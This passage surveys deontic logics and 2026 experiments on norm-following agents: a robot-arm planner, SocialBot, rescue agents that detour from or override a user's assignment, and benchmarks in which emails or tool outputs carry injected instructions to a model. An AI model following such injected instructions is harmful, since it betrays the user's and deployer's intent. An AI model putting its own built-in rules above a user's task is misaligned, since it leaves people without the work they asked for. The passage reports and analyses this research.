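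In Willer's basic system, a state accepts "she might have to send it" exactly when it accepts "she ought to send it", because both "might" and "ought" are tests. To separate the two, he replaces the single deontic context with a set of contexts, one for each way of settling what the norms require. A state accepts "ought" only if every context supports it, while "might have to" needs only one. If one context includes the auditor rule and another leaves it out, the assistant might have to send the file and might have to keep it. This describes her situation well, but she can't use it to decide what to do, because the contexts have no probabilities.

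Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can express beliefs about norms as well as facts. But if the assistant is unsure whether a norm exists, the worst-case rule counts a violation of it at full weight, so an instruction that the manager has probably withdrawn matters as much as one that is certainly in force. Their fast method for finding the best decision translates the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimization task. The method works only if the agent has a definite belief about each norm she isn't choosing herself.

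Another option is to treat "the auditor rule is in force" as an uncertain fact. In Deontic Action Model Logic, for example, the manager could have withdrawn the rule in some worlds, and those worlds would have different desirability values. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the caller is the auditor and, independently, a 90% chance that the rule is still in force. If the assistant were certain of one, a 90% chance of the other would be high enough for her to send the file. But the chance that both are true is 81%, which is below 5/6, so she should withhold it.

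This calculation assumes the two ways of wrongly sending the file are equally bad. Sending it to the real auditor after the rule has lapsed is surely less serious than sending it to an impostor. If the loss from that mistake is 3 instead of 10, the expected loss from sending is 10 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.27. The expected loss from withholding is 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, so she should send the file after all.

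## What artificial agents built on these ideas do

The assistant with the confidential file is given the facts and rules, and only has to work out what she ought to do. A working artificial agent also has to get its facts from a camera or a conversation and turn its duties into actions. Several systems from 2026 attempt this.

### How a law constrains a plan

Waldner and colleagues built a planner for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. Each task is to move the cube from an outer cell to the opposite one, and the direct route runs through the centre. The laws use defeasible deontic logic. These are the main ones:

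- The centre ban: the cube ought not to be in the centre cell.
- The green rule: if a sign in the scene is green, the cube may be in the centre. This rule is superior to the ban.
- The yellow rule: if the sign is yellow, the cube ought to enter a yellow cell.
- The exit rule: the cube ought to stay out of the centre, and failing that (⊗) it ought to leave.

When the cube reaches a yellow cell, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red otherwise. The arm can therefore earn permission to take the direct route.

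When the sign is red, another law requires the cube to be in the centre. This law deliberately conflicts with the centre ban, and the two are not ranked against each other. Neither obligation is provable, so the cube may enter the centre or stay out. A further law requires the arm to stop whenever both are permitted, which is a sensible response to an unresolved conflict. But under the usual definition of weak permission, the arm would also have to stop at a green sign, because the cube may then enter the centre but doesn't have to. The arm does move at a green sign, so the implementation must use a narrower notion of permission.

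At each step, the planner builds a tree of possible sequences of up to three pushes. A learned world model predicts the result of each push, and a small additional model, called a probe, reads the cube's position from that prediction. Waldner and colleagues compare three agents that treat the law differently. The "realistic" agent ignores it. The "social" agent discards every push that would put the cube somewhere illegal. The "deviant" agent adds a penalty of half a cell's width for each violation, so it breaks the law when the shortcut is worth more than the penalty. Each agent ran 400 times.

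| Agent | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre ban |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The social agent reaches the goal less often because a breach turns the sign red, and then the arm has to stop. Most of its breaches come from faulty perception. The agent obeyed the full set of laws in 64.7% of runs, but in 93% when the simulator gave it exact positions. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised the 64.7% figure to 88.7%.

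Perception errors also create duties that the agent should not have. The social agent derived a duty to leave the centre 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not there. The logic takes "the cube is in the centre" as given, so the arm had to repair a breach that had never happened.

A law can also have ambiguities that only become apparent when it is implemented. The centre ban might apply to the middle of the cube or to all of it, and to the whole path or only to the places where the cube comes to rest. Depending on the reading, the social agent obeyed the ban in 65.5% to 97.8% of the same runs. Deriving the duties took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per push.

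### When the rules change during a task

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues made the sign turn white at the third step and added a law at the same step that the cube ought to return to its starting cell if the sign is white. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those a green sign had permitted it to be there. The exit rule brought the cube back to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs, and the cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

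The planner can therefore take up a new law during a task. However, the 112 cubes lost their permission because the sign changed, and they would have lost it even without the new law. The experiment changes a fact and a norm at the same time, and it removes no law.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, test SocialBot, a program whose users change their instructions. It talks to people about what they like and tracks what it may pass on to others. It runs on Companion, the architecture for which the same researchers planned their 2024 calculus. In SocialBot, unlike in that calculus, a general permission covers every specific case, so "you may share my medical records" permits sharing each of them. If a user has said nothing about sharing, SocialBot assumes she forbids it.

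| What the user has said | Result |
|---|---|
| A ban, then a permission that is equally broad or narrower | The permission prevails where it applies |
| A permission, then a ban that is equally broad or broader | The ban cancels the permission |
| A permission and a narrower ban, in either order | The ban prevails where it applies |
| A permission and a ban that partly overlap, in either order | The ban prevails in the overlap |

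The later instruction applies in the first two cases, but in the other two the ban applies regardless of when the user stated it. For example, a user called Plato says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. This priority for bans protects privacy, but it also prevents a user from lifting a narrow ban with a broader permission later.

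SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues, each with two likes, two norms and one question. Olson and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, so the result shows that the program reliably applies its rules to simple English sentences, but not that users would agree with those rules.

A more serious limitation is that SocialBot treats every obligation as a permission. The instruction "You must share my health conditions with my children" makes sharing them acceptable but gives the program no reason to do it. Such an assistant would be permitted, but not obliged, to send the file when the auditor asks.

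### Carrying a duty from one action to the next

The robot arm and SocialBot recompute their duties from the rules. A dynamic theory instead specifies how each action changes existing duties. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) gives such a theory for duties that an agent creates by her own actions. In its example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates a duty to notify the manager.

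The situation calculus describes the world after any sequence of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The main difficulty is the *frame problem*, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. Raymond Reiter, who also introduced default logic, solved it with one axiom for each property F that can change. F holds after an action exactly when the action makes F true, or F was already true and the action does not make it false.

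Kalala and colleagues apply this solution to obligations. As in standard deontic logic, something is obligatory in a situation if it holds in all its ideal alternatives. An axiom then specifies how each action changes the alternatives. After an ordinary action, such as walking to the door, the new alternatives are the old ones followed by the same action. After the agent unlocks the door, the new alternatives are the old ones followed by some action that leaves the door locked.

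According to a theorem in the paper, a duty to make F true begins when an action produces it. The duty continues after every action that leaves F false, and ends with the first action after which F is true.

Ending a duty once it is fulfilled suits tasks that the agent can complete, but not bans. "Do not send the file" is a duty to keep the file unsent. If the assistant opens an email, the file is still unsent afterwards, so the duty counts as fulfilled and ends.

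The axiom for ending a duty also has a problem. When the agent notifies the manager, the axiom keeps only the alternatives in which the manager has *not* been notified. But all the alternatives now include notifying him, so none are left, and everything becomes obligatory. To end a duty, the axiom would have to add alternatives, which raises the question of which ones to add, as granting a permission does.

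### Answering a question by working backwards

Kalala and colleagues use *regression* to find out whether a duty holds after a series of actions. Regression removes the last action and rewrites the question to be about the situation before it. After enough steps, the question is only about the initial situation, S₀, and we can answer it from the initial facts.

Suppose the agent unlocks the door at time 10 and presses its button at time 20. Does she still have a duty to get it locked?

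1. The example treats pressing the button as an action that neither creates nor ends a duty. The question becomes whether she has the duty immediately after unlocking the door.
2. Unlocking creates a duty to have the door locked. The question becomes whether there is some action a′ for which the following ought to hold in S₀: if the door is locked, it will be locked after a′.

The paper's example stops here, but we can finish it. If a′ is the action of locking the door, the door will be locked after a′ in any case, so the answer is yes.

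The second step yields too many duties. It also implies that unlocking this door gives the agent a duty to be at a different door, because we can choose walking to the other door as a′. The rule should require the result to hold after *every* action that leaves the first door locked. With this correction, the agent still has a duty to get the door locked but no longer has one to walk to the other door.

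The theory has not yet been implemented in a working agent. Kalala and colleagues plan to use it for smart contracts and leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work.

### When the task conflicts with other duties

An instruction may also conflict with something the agent discovers while carrying it out. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies this with a simulated rescue vehicle. A user tells the vehicle to rescue one particular person, but it may come across others who need help. It can carry two people, and each person has a deadline of 45 time units. It can drive through hazard zones, but doing so violates a norm.

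All five agents in the study start with the same plan and differ in how they may change it. The most careful one, called "dutiful", considers a detour when it has room for another person and someone is nearby. It makes the detour only if three conditions hold:

1. The detour satisfies the ban on hazard zones.
2. The vehicle can still reach the assigned person in time.
3. Picking up the extra person increases a score based on how many people it has rescued, is carrying or has lost, minus the time spent and the exposure to hazards.

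The agent then puts the detour at the front of its task list and rebuilds the rest of the plan. Under a separate rule for avoiding hazards, it replaces its next step if another available step leads to a state that is better according to the norms. This comparison of states is closer to a ranking of worlds than to a set of rules with exceptions.

Each agent faced the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with a time penalty for driving through hazards and once without. The table gives the results without the penalty.

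| Agent | Makes detours for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned task | Completed the assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also rescued more people on average than the utilitarian-deontic agent (1.54 against 1.36). With the time penalty, the amoral agent completed 72.6% of its tasks and the deontic agent completed 81.3%, because the shorter route through hazards often took longer.

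Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that protecting the assigned task is a separate part of moral decision-making. The results support this, but the comparison is flawed because the dutiful agent is allowed only one detour per mission, while the utilitarian-deontic agent has no such limit. In a vehicle with two places, an agent that picks up two other people has no room for the person it was sent to rescue. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the limit on detours.

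The utilitarian agents are also short-sighted. Their score rises by 50 points when they pick someone up and falls by one point for each unit of time, so a short detour usually looks worthwhile. They compare scores only up to the moment of pick-up, so they can miss that the assigned person will die later. An agent that calculated the final outcome might do much better without any separate commitment to the task.

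Without the penalty, the amoral agent could always save the assigned person, while the deontic and dutiful agents, which avoided hazards, failed in almost one case in five. For these two agents, the hazard ban outranks the user's instruction, even when a life is at stake. That ranking is part of the program, so a user cannot change it with a new instruction.

### Giving a language model a choice of logics

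The agents so far use rules or scores that someone has written in a formal language. A language model can do some of that translation from ordinary English. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, test how much the choice of logic matters when a model translates and a separate program checks the proof. They compare four logics:

- ordinary first-order logic, which has no operator for obligation
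- standard deontic logic
- a dyadic logic that ranks worlds
- Carmo and Jones's logic, with its separate operators for ideal and actual obligations.

Each of the 103 cases has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. The language model translates all three into the chosen logic, and the theorem prover Isabelle tries to find a proof. If Isabelle fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The prover applies the logic, so the study does not show that the model itself reasons in it.

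GPT-4o with standard deontic logic had the best result, 77.67% (80 of the 103 cases). This logic also needed the fewest revisions. GPT-4o and the other model, DeepSeek-V1, struggled with first-order logic overall, although that logic did best on common-sense cases. The two dyadic logics led to more syntax errors, but Carmo and Jones's logic had the shortest average solving time. Both models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the ranking of the logics might change with newer models.

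Standard deontic logic scored highest despite its trouble with Chisholm's four sentences. A high score does not mean that a logic represents obligations well, because the model can revise the explanation until the proof works. In one case, a patient refuses a simple life-saving treatment while severely confused by a fever. With standard deontic logic, the model added that you ought to give the treatment if its benefit is the main consideration and the reason against it is undercut. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the explanation was still not valid.

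Only Carmo and Jones's logic succeeded in this case. In the model, the reasons for and against treatment are conditional obligations, and a further premise gives the patient's wellbeing precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. Horty's theory could express the point more directly, with a rule that excludes the refusal as a reason when the patient is confused. Farjami and colleagues did not test default logic, defeasible logic or update semantics. The premises also do not change during a case.

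### Whose message a language model follows

Most studies of language models and conflicting instructions send a model two incompatible messages and check which one it follows, without using a theorem prover. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) assumes a common ordering of sources. The system message, which normally comes from whoever deploys the model, ranks above the user's message, which ranks above the output of tools, such as the text of a web page. The benchmark tests all three pairs of sources, with the competing instructions in various languages, and measures how much performance falls when the lower-ranked instruction is added.

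This policy uses rank, not recency or specificity, so it cannot settle a conflict between two messages from the same user.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the security company HiddenLayer, measure how well models comply with the ordering in *IH-Benchmark*. Their benchmark has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one. For example, the system message may forbid the word "example", and the user then asks for "a couple of examples". In other scenarios, the user asks for a summary of her emails, one of which contains an instruction to the model.

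Across 32 model configurations, each run five times, overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user over a tool in 69.6%, with the types of instruction weighted equally. A model that did well on the first kind of conflict did not necessarily do well on the second. Several models were better at refusing unauthorized actions than at ignoring instructions to change the language or factual content of an answer. Stricter wording in the system message helped some models.

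These figures do not show whether the models compare ranks or just follow the first instruction they receive. Every scenario has a single user message, which usually comes after the system message and before the tool output, so the higher-ranked instruction is also the earlier one. To separate the two explanations, a benchmark would need cases in which the higher-ranked instruction arrives last.

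*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines a model's internal activations for signs of how it settles such conflicts. Of the eight models tested, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user's message, and for others the source made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its activations still indicated which instruction it would follow. Changing those activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. This is good evidence that the activations influence the choice, though the experiment covered only one model and four conflicts over things like format and wording. It does not show that the model has a priority ordering over rules, as a defeasible theory does.

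### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments withdraws an instruction and checks whether its effects disappear. SocialBot comes closest, because a later permission can override a ban, but the ban remains on record. The robot planner gains a law but loses none, and the rescue vehicle keeps the same assignment throughout.

None of these papers compares an update system with a defeasible system on the same task. A fair test would give both systems the same messages and facts in the same order. After each one, the testers would check what each system outputs for what the agent ought to do next and which instructions she has broken. Two useful cases would be a general ban that follows a specific exception, and a ban that the manager issues twice but withdraws once. For the first case, the testers would also need to establish whether the person who issued the ban meant to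 cancel the exception.
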